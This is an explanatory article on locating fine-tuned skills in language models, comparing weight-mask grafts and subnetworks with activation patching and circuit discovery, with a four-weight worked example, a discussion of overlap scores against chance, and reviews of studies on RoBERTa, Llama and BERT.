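# Locating a fine-tuned skill with weight masks and with circuit discovery

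## Two ways to say where a skill is located

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first pre-train it on a large body of general text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune the base model on examples of a narrower task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and it learns to do what it previously did badly or not at all. In skill localisation, researchers try to find which part of the network carries that new ability. A skill, in this literature, is the ability to do one task, measured by performance on that task's data.

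Weight-mask methods look for a small set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whose fine-tuned values are enough to give the network the skill. Circuit discovery looks for the components and connections whose activity produces the behaviour while the model processes a particular text. Both approaches pick out a small part of a large network, but the two parts can differ because the methods compare different things. An example network with four weights shows why.

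### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are fixed once training ends, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from an input, change with every input. A claim about weights is therefore about the model itself, while a claim about activations is always about a particular set of inputs.

The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared channel from which each component takes its input and to which it adds its output. The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's, which is why *Mechanistic Indicators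 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares heads to routers. An MLP layer works within a single token's stream and processes what the heads have brought there. In a model that writes text from left to right, a head can draw only on the current token and those before it, but in an encoder such as RoBERTa, which takes in a whole text at once, it can also draw on later tokens.

Because every component adds its output to the stream, the contents of the stream are a plain sum. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, write it layer by layer:

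stream after layer i = stream after layer i − 1 + outputs of the heads in layer i + output of the MLP in layer i

The input to any component is therefore the token's original representation plus the outputs of all the components before it. This makes the model a graph, where each component is a node and each term in a component's input sum is an edge from the node that produced the term. Cutting an edge removes that term from one component's input but leaves it in the input of every other component that receives it.

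An edge in this sense has no weights of its own. How strongly a signal passes along it depends on weights in both the sender and the receiver, so fine-tuning can strengthen the connection by changing the weights in either one.

### Grafts and subnetworks

Write B for the weights of the base model and T for the weights of the fine-tuned model. The update is the difference between them, D = T − B, one number per weight. Ordinary fine-tuning can move nearly every weight in a model, so a list of the weights that changed may locate nothing. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked instead how few of the changes one has to keep. They use a weight mask m, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight, to build what they call a graft:

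G(m) = m ⊙ T + (1 − m) ⊙ B

The sign ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The graft takes the fine-tuned value where the mask is one and the base value where it is zero. Rearranging the formula gives G(m) = B + m ⊙ D, the base model plus the part of the update that the mask selects. A good mask selects a small share of the weights (its density) and gives a graft that does the task about as well as the fully fine-tuned model.

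Panigrahi and colleagues worked with weights because a neuron's activations depend on both the input and many other weights, and they wanted one compact location for the whole task. In RoBERTa, they trained masks with a density of 0.01% (fewer than 8,500 weights) that recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned performance. They also tried simply choosing the weights that changed most during fine-tuning, but at low densities those masks did much worse than the trained ones. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the skill depends on it.

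A subnetwork looks like a small variation on the same idea:

S(m) = m ⊙ T

Here every weight outside the mask is zero. A graft keeps the whole base model, including its vocabulary, its grammar and whatever else was already useful for the task, while a subnetwork has to supply all of that from the weights it keeps. When Panigrahi and colleagues searched for masks under this rule, without any re-training, even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed to capture the skill. Yu and colleagues do report subnetworks that work well with a fraction of the weights, so the failure at 90% may be partly due to the search method or the tasks. Still, the contrast within one study is large, and it helps in interpreting the 0.01% figure, which measures how little of the update the base model needed rather than how much of the model the task uses.

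### Patching and circuits

Activation patching replaces activations without changing any weights. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it with factual recall, asking which internal parts lead a model to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with its saved value from the Louvre run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information travels. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, counts three runs per experiment: one unpatched run on each prompt and one patched run.

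In symbols, let z be the chosen activation, z(x) its natural value on input x, and z(x′) its value on the other input. If P is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, then the effect of the patch is

effect = P(output on x, with z = z(x)) − P(output on x, with z = z(x′))

What the experiment can find depends on the second prompt. A patch from the Louvre prompt traces the landmark, while a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt traces the language and may miss factual recall entirely. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the two prompts are about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them finds components that handle the person but misses any that make the answer a country, since both prompts call for one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), with experiments on models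 of up to six billion parameters, also found that different output measures and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Patching can also go in two directions. Denoising patches activations from a good run into one where the behaviour is broken, to see what is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches activations from a broken run into a good one, to see what is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose component C works only if both A and B send it the right signal. Restoring just one of them does not make C work, so denoising misses both, while noising finds both. If C needs the right signal from only one of them, breaking either one alone does no harm, and only denoising shows that each is sufficient.

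A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that researchers claim to be responsible for a behaviour. To test the claim, they keep the activations inside the circuit and replace those outside it. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, write this, too, with a mask of zeros and ones:

z = m ⊙ z(x) + (1 − m) ⊙ z̃

The formula has the same form as the graft formula, but its mask has an entry for each activation and blends two sets of activations inside one model, while a graft blends the weights of two models. The replacement value z̃ may be zero, the activation's average over many inputs, or its value on one other input. Researchers call all of these ablation and disagree about which is right. A test on edges works the same way, but replaces single terms in the sum that makes up a component's input.

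Researchers judge a circuit by three standards. Faithfulness is how well the selected part of the model alone reproduces what the full model does. Completeness is how far the behaviour disappears when only that part is removed. Minimality is how small the part is, although Heimersheim and Nanda point out that many studies do not claim to have found the smallest one. Patching every edge one at a time takes many runs, so researchers often use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all those patches at once from gradients.

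### An example with four weights

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = u1·x1

h2 = u2·x2

y = v1·h1 + v2·h2

The task is addition. After fine-tuning, all four weights equal 1, so y = x1 + x2. Two different base models could have been fine-tuned into this network. In version A, the base model had v2 = 0 and its other weights at 1. It computed h2 correctly and then multiplied it by zero on the way to the output. In version B, the base model had u2 = 0 and its other weights at 1. The weight from h2 to the output was already 1, but h2 was always zero. Both base models compute y = x1.

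The two versions have different grafts. In version A, fine-tuning changes only v2, so the mask is {v2}, and copying that one value into the base model gives it the whole skill. In version B, the mask is {u2}. Neither mask works in the other version. For example, copying the fine-tuned u2 into the base model of version A replaces a 1 with a 1, so the output stays at x1.

The two fine-tuned models, by contrast, have exactly the same parameters, so any experiment that uses only the fine-tuned model gives the same result for both. On the input (2, 3), the hidden values are 2 and 3 and the output is 5. On the input (2, 7), the second hidden value, h2, is 7. Patching that 7 into the first run changes the output from 5 to 2 + 7 = 9. This shows that h2 carries the second number to the output, but not whether fine-tuning built the part that computes h2 or the part that uses it.

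Patching can also miss part of a circuit. With the same pair of inputs, patching h1 from the run on (2, 7) into the run on (2, 3) leaves the output at 5, because x1 is 2 in both. An experimenter who tried only this pair would leave h1 out of the circuit for addition. Patching h1 from a run on (6, 3) instead changes the output to 6 + 3 = 9, which shows that h1 belongs in the circuit.

A subnetwork needs all four weights. Setting u2 or v2 to zero lowers the output on (2, 3) to 2, and setting u1 or v1 to zero lowers it to 3. So the graft has a density of 25% and the subnetwork has a density of 100%, for the same skill in the same model. The densities differ because the task needs the path from x1 to the output, which the base model already had.

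| Method | What it compares | What it holds fixed | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graft | Fine-tuned model with base model | The inputs | {v2} | {u2} |
| Subnetwork | Fine-tuned weights with zero | The inputs | All four weights | All four weights |
| Patching h2 | One input with another | All the weights | Output 5 becomes 9 | Output 5 becomes 9 |

Three questions are easy to confuse: where the weights changed, which weights the task needs, and which activations matter on a given set of inputs. In this network the changed weight and the graft are the same, because only one weight changed. In a real model they differ as well, because the update changes far more weights than the graft keeps.

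An experimenter who still has the base model can recover the history by patching across models. On (2, 3), the fine-tuned model has h2 = 3. Copying that value into the base model of version A leaves the output at 2, because v2 is still zero, while copying it into the base model of version B changes the output to 5. This method depends on a comparison with the base model, which a circuit found in the fine-tuned model alone does not include.

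Grafts can also miss important weights, a problem similar to one Heimersheim and Nanda describe for patching. Suppose a third base model starts with u2 and v2 both at 0.1. It outputs 2.03 on (2, 3), and fine-tuning raises this to 5. Grafting only u2 or only v2 gives 2.3, so each change by itself brings less than a tenth of the improvement. But undoing either change in the fine-tuned model loses more than nine tenths of the improvement. Someone who tested whether each weight was sufficient by itself would conclude that neither is important, which is one reason to search for a whole mask at once.

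If the task is subtraction instead, fine-tuning version A moves v2 from 0 to −1, and the network computes y = x1 − x2. The mask is still {v2}, and the same nodes and edges carry the computation. On (2, 3) the output is −1, and patching in h2 = 7 lowers it by 4 to −5, whereas the adding network's output rose by 4. The two tasks therefore can't be distinguished from a list of locations, whether of weights or of edges, but they can be from the value of v2 or the direction in which the output moved. With four weights, this is easy to see by eye. With 8,500 weights spread through a deep non-linear network, a printout of the values explains very little, and most of the work of finding out what the located part computes remains.

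### Both kinds of experiment on one set of models

Nobody appears to have trained a sparse grafting mask and searched for a circuit in the same fine-tuned language model. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) came closest in *Deneb-Vritra*, where they ran patching and coarse grafts on the same checkpoints. They studied Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each answer option has a short name and a one-sentence description, and Laya scores the option at a special marker token placed in front of it. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the name. Their ordinary fine-tuned version did so on 58.8% of 951 synthetic questions, compared with 10.9% for another version fine-tuned on data that included altered and misplaced names.

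The activation experiments gave a fairly precise location. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17, out of 28, cut the ordinary version's rate of following the name from 66.9% to 16.2% on a sample of 320 questions, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. Patching gave a consistent result, with marker activations from an unaltered run beginning to restore most of the right answer's lead at layer 16. The sibling used the same layers. Blocking its attention to the descriptions there raised its rate of following the name from 11.2% to 55.9%. The retraining had therefore left the old route in place and strengthened a competing one.

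There was no such band in the weights. The researchers copied whole layers from the sibling into the ordinary version and tested it on two sets of answer options that they had not used in the search for components. The model followed the name on 75.0% of these questions with nothing copied and on 14.4% with everything copied. Copying only layers 0 to 13 gave 35.0%, and copying only layers 14 to 27 gave 35.6%. So each half of the encoder produced about 65% of the full reduction by itself, including the half that contains none of the layers where the name is decisive. Khan and colleagues had predicted less than 30% for the first half. In another pair of checkpoints, the two shares were 21% and 45%. The shares add up to well over 100% in the first pair and well under 100% in the second, as one would expect if changes in different layers can sometimes substitute for each other and sometimes work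 only together. The researchers call the graft a decomposition of what they copied and decline to call it a localisation.

The study is a single preprint that tests one architecture on synthetic questions. Each graft moves half the encoder between two models fine-tuned from the same base, so the study cannot show which weights a sparse mask against the base model would have selected. It does show that the pattern in the four-weight example also occurs in a working model. Activations matter in a narrow range of layers, and weight changes in other layers alter the outcome just as much.

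### How to read an overlap score

Many studies in this field compare two masks, for two tasks or from two methods, and report how far they overlap. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of entries that both masks select divided by the number that at least one selects. It runs from 0 for masks with nothing in common to 1 for identical masks. Even a low score can be strong evidence of overlap, depending on the density of the masks.

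Suppose that two masks each select a share p of the entries at random. Both select a given entry with probability p², and at least one selects it with probability 2p − p². The ratio of these probabilities, p/(2 − p), is the Jaccard score expected by chance. Ecologists use the same score to test whether two species tend to live on the same islands. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that the expected value for densities p and q is pq/(p + q − pq), and they recommend judging a score by its distance from that value.

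Two masks with a density of 50% would have an IoU of 33% by chance. The IoU expected by chance falls to 5.3% at a density of 10%, about 0.5% at 1%, and about 0.005% at 0.01%. Even an IoU of 1% between two masks with a density of 0.01% is therefore about 200 times what chance would produce.

Mondorf and colleagues studied relatively dense circuits. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations, such as copying or reversing a sequence, and found a circuit for each as a mask over activations. Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuit for copying keeps about 13% of the activations and the one for repeating about 20%, so chance would give that pair an IoU of roughly 0.09, and a score in the usual range would be two to three times as high. The circuit for prepending keeps 39%, and two random masks of that size would have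 an IoU of 0.24, so a score in the usual range would be about what chance gives. Readers therefore need the densities to tell whether an IoU is above chance.

Other overlap scores have different chance levels. Mondorf and colleagues also report intersection over minimum, which divides by the size of the smaller mask to show whether one circuit contains another. Its chance level is the density of the larger mask. Panigrahi and colleagues divide the intersection of masks i and j by the size of mask j, so the chance level is the density of mask i. They describe the masks for different tasks as almost disjoint, with slightly more overlap between similar tasks. At a density of 0.01%, masks with a 3% overlap could be described as almost disjoint, but that overlap would be 300 times the chance level.

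However, real masks are not scattered evenly over a model, so they can easily overlap more than chance predicts. If two masks of density 0.01% both fall within the same 1% of the weights, perhaps because fine-tuning on any task moves those weights most, their expected IoU rises a hundredfold to 0.5% even when the tasks share nothing else. A stricter comparison would use random masks with the same number of entries in each layer and component type as the real ones. Masks can also overlap without serving the same function. In the string-editing model, the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had some of the highest overlap scores, between 0.36 and 0.42, yet they did worse on one another's tasks than other circuits did.

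The IoU of a weight mask and a circuit is undefined until both are expressed in the same units, because the mask selects weights and the circuit selects activations or edges. It is safer to compare the share of the mask's weights in each component, relative to the component's size, than to count a head or an MLP layer as selected whenever the mask includes any of its weights. Counting that way can greatly inflate the mask's density. RoBERTa-base has 144 attention heads, so a mask of 8,500 weights could include some from every head, and it would then contain any circuit of heads.

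## Grafting fine-tuned weights into RoBERTa

Panigrahi and colleagues looked for fine-tuned skills in RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer encoder. They froze its word embeddings, which left about 85 million weights. A network with four weights has only 16 possible masks, but one with 85 million has far too many to find the best graft by trying them all. They therefore chose the mask through a second, much shorter round of training, in which the weights stay fixed and only the mask changes.

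### Searching for the mask

Let L be the loss, the measure of error on the task that training tries to reduce. With B for the base weights and D for the update, as before, the ideal mask solves

minimise L(B + m ⊙ D) over all masks m with at most s ones

Gradient descent can't solve this directly, because each entry of m is either zero or one and gradients need something that varies smoothly. Panigrahi and colleagues let the entries take values in between, using the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They also began with a guess, a starting mask m₀ of the weights that moved most during fine-tuning, and trained one number S per weight that controls the departure from that guess:

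m = m₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − m₀) ⊙ σ(S)

When σ(S) is near 0 everywhere, m is almost the same as m₀. Where σ(S) rises towards 1, the entry flips, which adds the weight to the mask if it was outside m₀ and removes it if it was inside. The researchers started every σ(S) close to 0 and took only 100 gradient steps, which keeps the number of flips low without an explicit penalty on the mask's size. For the main results, m₀ held the top 0.001% of weights, about 850 of them, and the finished mask held at most ten times as many.

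The gradient shows what this search rewards. For a weight k outside the starting mask, with current value wₖ in the graft,

∂L/∂Sₖ = Dₖ · (∂L/∂wₖ) · σ(Sₖ)(1 − σ(Sₖ))

Sₖ grows when the product of the first two factors is negative, which happens when moving the weight towards its fine-tuned value would lower the loss. A large change to a weight hardly raises Sₖ if the loss barely depends on that weight, which helps to explain why the most-moved weights make a poor mask by themselves. The search recomputes the slopes for the current graft at every step, so it can select two changes that help mainly in combination. The last factor is tiny while σ(S) is near 0, and the changes in D are small too, which is presumably why the learning rate was 10 million.

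### How much of the skill the graft keeps

All 13 tasks are classification tasks. Seven concern a single sentence, such as whether a film review is positive or what topic a news item covers. The other six concern a pair, such as whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest of the common training algorithms. They put each input into a template with a blank, and the model's answer was the word it predicted for the blank. The training sets had 64 or 4,096 examples per class.

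With 4,096 examples per class and masks of at most 0.01%, average scores fell from 92.0 to 91.3 on the single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 on the sentence pairs. Every task tested with this much data reached the 95% recovery mentioned earlier, but with 64 examples per class, three of the 13 tasks recovered only 93% to 94%.

A percentage of the final score overstates how much of the improvement from fine-tuning a graft keeps, though, because the base model already gets many of the answers right. Panigrahi and colleagues also report grafts with random masks on four of the tasks. These are a reasonable stand-in for the base model, because even a hundredfold increase in their density adds no more than two points. The table uses them as the baseline to calculate how much of the improvement the trained graft keeps. It also includes grafts chosen by Fisher information, a control described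 below.

| Task | Fine-tuned | Trained graft | Fisher graft | Random graft | Share of improvement kept by trained graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 101% |
| AG News (topic of news items) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 94% |
| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 | 91% |
| QQP (do two questions match?) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 88% |

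*Scores at 4,096 examples per class and a mask density of 0.01%. QQP scores are F1, which combines precision and recall; the rest are accuracy.*

The result also holds in other settings, with larger masks. With roughly ten times the data (up to 50,000 training examples per class), masks about three times as large (0.03% of the weights) again recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on all four datasets tested. GPT-2 small, which writes text from left to right, needed masks of 0.05%, or up to 42,500 weights. The paper claims 95% recovery there too, but three of the sentence-pair tasks come out between 93% and 95%. *Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later trained masks for 12 of the same tasks in RoBERTa-base, with a direct penalty on mask size, and kept 99% of the fine-tuned score on average. Those masks covered 1% of the weights, a hundred times the share in the original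 masks.

The search may have learned the task itself instead of finding where fine-tuning had stored the skill, since it uses labelled examples and has a lot of freedom in choosing 8,500 weights from 85 million. The grafts tend to make the same mistakes as the fine-tuned models, which is some evidence against this. On SST-2, the graft and the fine-tuned model gave the same label 95.3% of the time, whereas two models with the same accuracies as these but unrelated errors would agree on about 86% of two-way questions. On QNLI the figures are 88.9% and about 76%. Some of this agreement must come from questions that are hard for any model, and from the base model they share. A more direct test would run the same search on an update from an unrelated task, or on random changes of the same size, but the published controls do not include one.

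### Where the graft and the fine-tuned model part ways

The graft and the fine-tuned model disagree on one QNLI question in nine, which also suggests that the graft is not just a compressed copy. They differ most in confidence. Panigrahi and colleagues measured calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Grafting lowered it from 7.5 to 2.5 points on single-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on sentence-pair tasks. The fully fine-tuned model gets every QNLI training example right but only 88% of the test examples, and it often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. The sparse graft can't fit the training set perfectly, and its training and test accuracy differ by only about one point. Much of the weight change that the mask leaves out presumably went into fitting particular training examples.

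The graft is also more accurate than the fully fine-tuned model on unfamiliar data. A model fine-tuned on MPQA, which covers opinions in news text, scored 77.6% on the film reviews of SST-2, while its graft scored 84.6%. A model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% on a two-label version of SNLI, another test of whether one sentence supports another, and its graft scored 80.1%. When the new data resembled the old, as with two sets of film reviews, the graft had little or no advantage. Across the four tests with a large shift, average accuracy fell steadily as the mask grew, from 80.1% at a density of 0.01% to 76.7% at 1% and 69.9% with the whole update.

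This matters more than the small loss of accuracy when comparing the masks with circuits. A faithful circuit has to reproduce the full model's mistakes too, but these masks were only required to do well on the task, and they improved on the full model in ways that would make a circuit less faithful. A circuit found in the fine-tuned model could include components that contribute to the model's overconfidence and that the graft left out.

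The positions of the changed weights also do not determine how the model behaves, since two models that differ from the base in exactly the same places can perform similarly on the task and very differently on related data. The researchers went back to the base model and trained only the weights in the mask, which gave the same positions new values. Accuracy on QNLI rose from the graft's 84.7% to 87.4%, almost that of full fine-tuning, but accuracy on SNLI dropped from 80.1% to 66.4%.

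### Masks that do not work

Grafting with random masks at a density of 0.01% leaves the model performing about as well as it did before. A mask of all the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, also did poorly, although it is ten times as dense. BitFit, an existing method that trains only the biases, reaches 87.8% on QNLI, so the biases can hold the skill when the other weights are frozen, but ordinary fine-tuning puts it elsewhere. As the previous section reported, setting the unselected weights to zero also fails.

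The remaining control uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in a weight. An earlier method called FISH selects the weights with the most Fisher information in the base model and trains only those. Grafts on these weights scored higher than grafts on random weights, but 1.6 points lower than trained masks on SST-2 and 19.6 points lower on QNLI. The weights to which the base model is most sensitive are evidently not always the ones whose changes produce the skill.

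At that density the two kinds of mask had an intersection over union of about 8% to 11%, which Panigrahi and colleagues describe as minimal. This is more than 1,500 times the 0.005% expected from random masks. At a density of 1%, the intersection over union was 1.1% to 2.3%, two to five times chance.

The huge ratio at the lower density may only reflect that both masks concentrate in the same types of weight, which is the problem with chance levels that the previous section raised. RoBERTa's 12 layers contain only about 37,000 LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers in the residual stream. If each mask placed half of its 8,500 entries at random among these weights, the expected overlap would be 3%, and if each placed all of its entries there, it would be 13%.

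Masks for different tasks seem to have different effects. In a model fine-tuned on eight tasks at once, grafting the mask for one task mostly helped that task and closely related ones. Combining the masks for a group of tasks kept about 70% of the improvement on that group, and ten further gradient steps raised this to about 80%, with little effect on other tasks. The benefit was not always mutual. The mask for MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, helped with QQP, but the QQP mask did not help with MRPC. These searches began with an empty mask. When the researchers started every search from the same set of weights, those that had moved most in fine-tuning, the masks overlapped more, so the overlap between two tasks depends partly on where the search starts.

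### The same skill without a sparse graft

The most serious limit on the result is that it depends on the training algorithm. Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on single tasks with AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, and found no sparse graft that performed well. They could find one again after adding an L1 penalty during fine-tuning, proportional to the total distance the weights move from their base values. Yet with the embeddings frozen, SGD and AdamW reach similar accuracy, so two models can be about equally good at a task even though a graft of a few thousand weights captures the skill in only one of them.

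A likely reason, which the paper does not test, is that AdamW scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Weights with small gradients then move nearly as far as weights with large ones, and the improvement comes from many small changes. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient and so concentrates the update. This can't be the whole explanation, because the eight-task model had sparse, task-specific grafts even when the researchers trained it with AdamW and no penalty. They speculate that having to serve several tasks at once pushes a model to keep them apart. (Reinforcement learning can also leave a sparse update without a mask or a penalty, as a later section describes.)

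A sparse graft thus partly reflects the training run. It shows that this run left the skill in a form that a few weight changes can transfer. Failing to find one doesn't show that the computation is spread across the whole network, since a model could use a few attention heads for a task but have learned to do so through small changes to millions of weights.

### Where the selected weights lie

For most tasks, but not AG News, the grafted weights were most common in the middle layers. Most were in the value weights of the attention heads, the first matrix of each MLP layer, or LayerNorm.

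Each type of weight has a known function, which hints at what fine-tuning changed. An attention head's query and key weights determine which tokens it draws on, and its value weights determine what it takes from them. A mask that favours value weights therefore suggests that the heads attend to the same tokens as before but pass on different information. The first matrix of an MLP layer determines which patterns in the stream the layer responds to, and the second determines what it then adds. LayerNorm weights are harder to interpret because each one scales a single entry of the stream for everything downstream, so it doesn't belong to any particular head or edge.

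These are guesses based on what each part of the model does, and the positions are not very stable. He et al. found different tasks in different layers, rarely the early ones, and describe their masks as lying mostly in LayerNorm. Most of a mask's weights can't be there, because a 1% mask holds over 800,000 weights and all the LayerNorm weights together would fill less than 5% of it. He et al. must mean that the masks include an unusually large share of the LayerNorm weights. The two studies use different mask densities and search methods, so comparing them does not show whether either set of positions is the right one, or whether many different masks would work.

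Some regularities may have little to do with the task. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) reports much denser grafts, at 40%, for models fine-tuned on three kinds of task, including code and following precise instructions. In the query and key matrices of the first layer, the weights left out by all three masks made up 97.8% of the region. Masks that keep very few weights will always share most of what they leave out, so it is more telling that the few weights they did keep read from nearly the same entries of the word embeddings. A position that turns up for every task probably reflects how fine-tuning works in general.

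The positions of the selected weights also don't identify a mechanism. Panigrahi and colleagues break their masks down by layer and by type of weight, but a layer's value weights cover 12 heads, and they don't report which heads contain most of the selected weights. They also don't report which inputs make the grafted weights matter or which later components use the result. Those questions are about activations, and they did no patching.

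### The missing comparison with circuits

No later study appears to have run both searches on one fine-tuned model. Khan and colleagues compared patching with grafts of whole layers. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two one attention head or one neuron (a hidden unit of an MLP layer) at a time. They used pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and six instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters.

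Both experiments used the same measure of success. The researchers ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream to get a direction that represents having registered the instruction. They then measured how far an intervention on the base model moved its residual stream in that direction. In the weight experiment, they copied one component's tuned weights into the base model. In the activation experiment, they kept the base model's own weights and gave it that component's activation from the tuned model's run on the same prompt.

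The two rankings had little in common for the capital-letters instruction. Activation patching ranked attention heads in the middle layers highest, while the weight experiment ranked neurons in the early layers highest. Removing a few of the top heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Removing the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stored the skill mainly in the early neurons and that the heads collect and pass on what those neurons produce. Similarly, when fine-tuning changes u2 in the four-weight network, patching finds h2 and everything that uses it.

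They tested the link by taking the 20 heads that patching ranked highest and tracing which earlier neurons had changed to supply the input each head uses. Of the neurons traced from the best-matching head, 54% to 57% were also on the weight experiment's list, averaged over the six instructions. Across all 20 heads, the average was 34% to 37%. This is the best available evidence that the two methods can lead to the same mechanism from different ends, but some of the overlap is built into the test. At the scale of neurons, the weight ranking relies on an estimate that multiplies each weight's change by a gradient, the same product that guides the mask search in RoBERTa. The tracing score multiplies the same changes by a gradient that passes through the head's input, so by the chain rule it is roughly the part of the first score that flows through that head.

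The study also could not have found most of what the RoBERTa masks selected, because its search left out two of the three weight types that Panigrahi and colleagues found most often. It copies only the query and output weights of attention heads, since several heads in some of these models share their keys and values, and it does not treat LayerNorm as a component. The contrast between early neurons in Llama and middle layers in RoBERTa may come from these omissions, from differences between the models, or from the difference between broad instruction tuning and training on a single classification task.

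A direct comparison would not need a large model. One could fine-tune RoBERTa on SST-2, train the mask, run edge attribution patching on the same weights, and check whether the weights selected by the mask are concentrated in the circuit's components. The mask search can use any labelled examples, but patching works best with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and film reviews do not come in such pairs. The tasks on which grafting has its clearest results are therefore among the harder ones for circuit discovery.

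## Masks on weights and masks on connections

Panigrahi and colleagues found their grafts by freezing a model's weights and training a mask of zeros and ones. Other researchers have trained masks to look for subnetworks and, later, for circuits. As the target of the search moved from single weights to the connections between components, researchers also changed what replaces the unselected parts and what the masked model has to reproduce.

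### Weight masks as a test of modularity

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (*Are Neural Nets Modular?*, 2020) asked whether ordinary neural networks divide into modules. A modular network would use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights whenever it needed the same function again. They trained a network on a whole task, froze it, and then trained a mask on one part of the task. They set every weight outside the mask to zero, leaving a subnetwork. Each weight began with a 90% chance of staying in, and a penalty lowered that chance unless the weight was useful.

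They masked weights because two functions can pass through the same hidden unit and still use different weights to compute its value. They compare such a unit to a wire. Patching the unit would show that it matters for both functions, but would not show that the two computations are separate.

In one experiment, networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each sum had its own input and output units. Both an LSTM, which is a type of recurrent network, and a simple feedforward network learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights, instead of using the same weights for both sums. The masks for the two sums had little in common. In the LSTM, the subnetwork for the first sum got that sum right 100% of the time and the second sum 1% of the time, the same as guessing. When the researchers inverted the mask, removing the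 weights it had selected and keeping the rest, accuracy on the first sum dropped to 2%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. In the feedforward network, inverting the mask gave 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second.

When one network had to add or multiply using the same input and output units, the masks for the two tasks overlapped most in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that how much tasks share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. The networks were small and the tasks were synthetic, but the results show that two masks with almost no overlap can contain the same algorithm.

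### Subnetwork probing

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used weight masks to study what a language model learns in pre-training. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as each word's part of speech, from the model's activations. A probe that is too simple can miss what the model has encoded, while a more powerful one, such as a multi-layer perceptron, can learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a subnetwork of the model that does the task, and added only a final layer to turn its output into labels.

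Their mask uses the hard-concrete distribution, which later work on circuits also uses. Each mask entry m has a trainable number θ. At every training step, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2·s − 0.1))

The second line stretches the sigmoid's range to −0.1 to 1.1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so m is often exactly zero or one but still varies smoothly in between. The constant β controls how often m lands in between. With β = 2/3, an entry with θ = 0 is exactly zero 17% of the time and exactly one 17% of the time. At θ = 3, it is exactly one 80% of the time and exactly zero 1%.

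Training minimises

average task loss with weights w ⊙ m + λ · (average of σ(θ + β·log 11) over all entries)

The sigmoid in the second term is the probability that an entry is not zero, so its average is the expected density of the mask. The factor λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes a larger mask. Cao and colleagues kept it at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half, and held it constant for the rest.

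The researchers applied the method to BERT, an encoder much like RoBERTa, without fine-tuning it first. The main experiments used one binary mask entry per neuron, or tens of thousands in total, whereas the perceptron probe has about 1.2 million real-valued parameters. As a control, they ran both probes on copies of BERT with random weights, which should contain no skill.

| Task | Probe | Pre-trained BERT | Random encoder, pre-trained embeddings | All weights random |
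|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Perceptron | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Perceptron | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Perceptron | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

*Scores in per cent. Dependency parsing means working out which word each word depends on grammatically, and how. Named entities are the names of people, places and organisations.*

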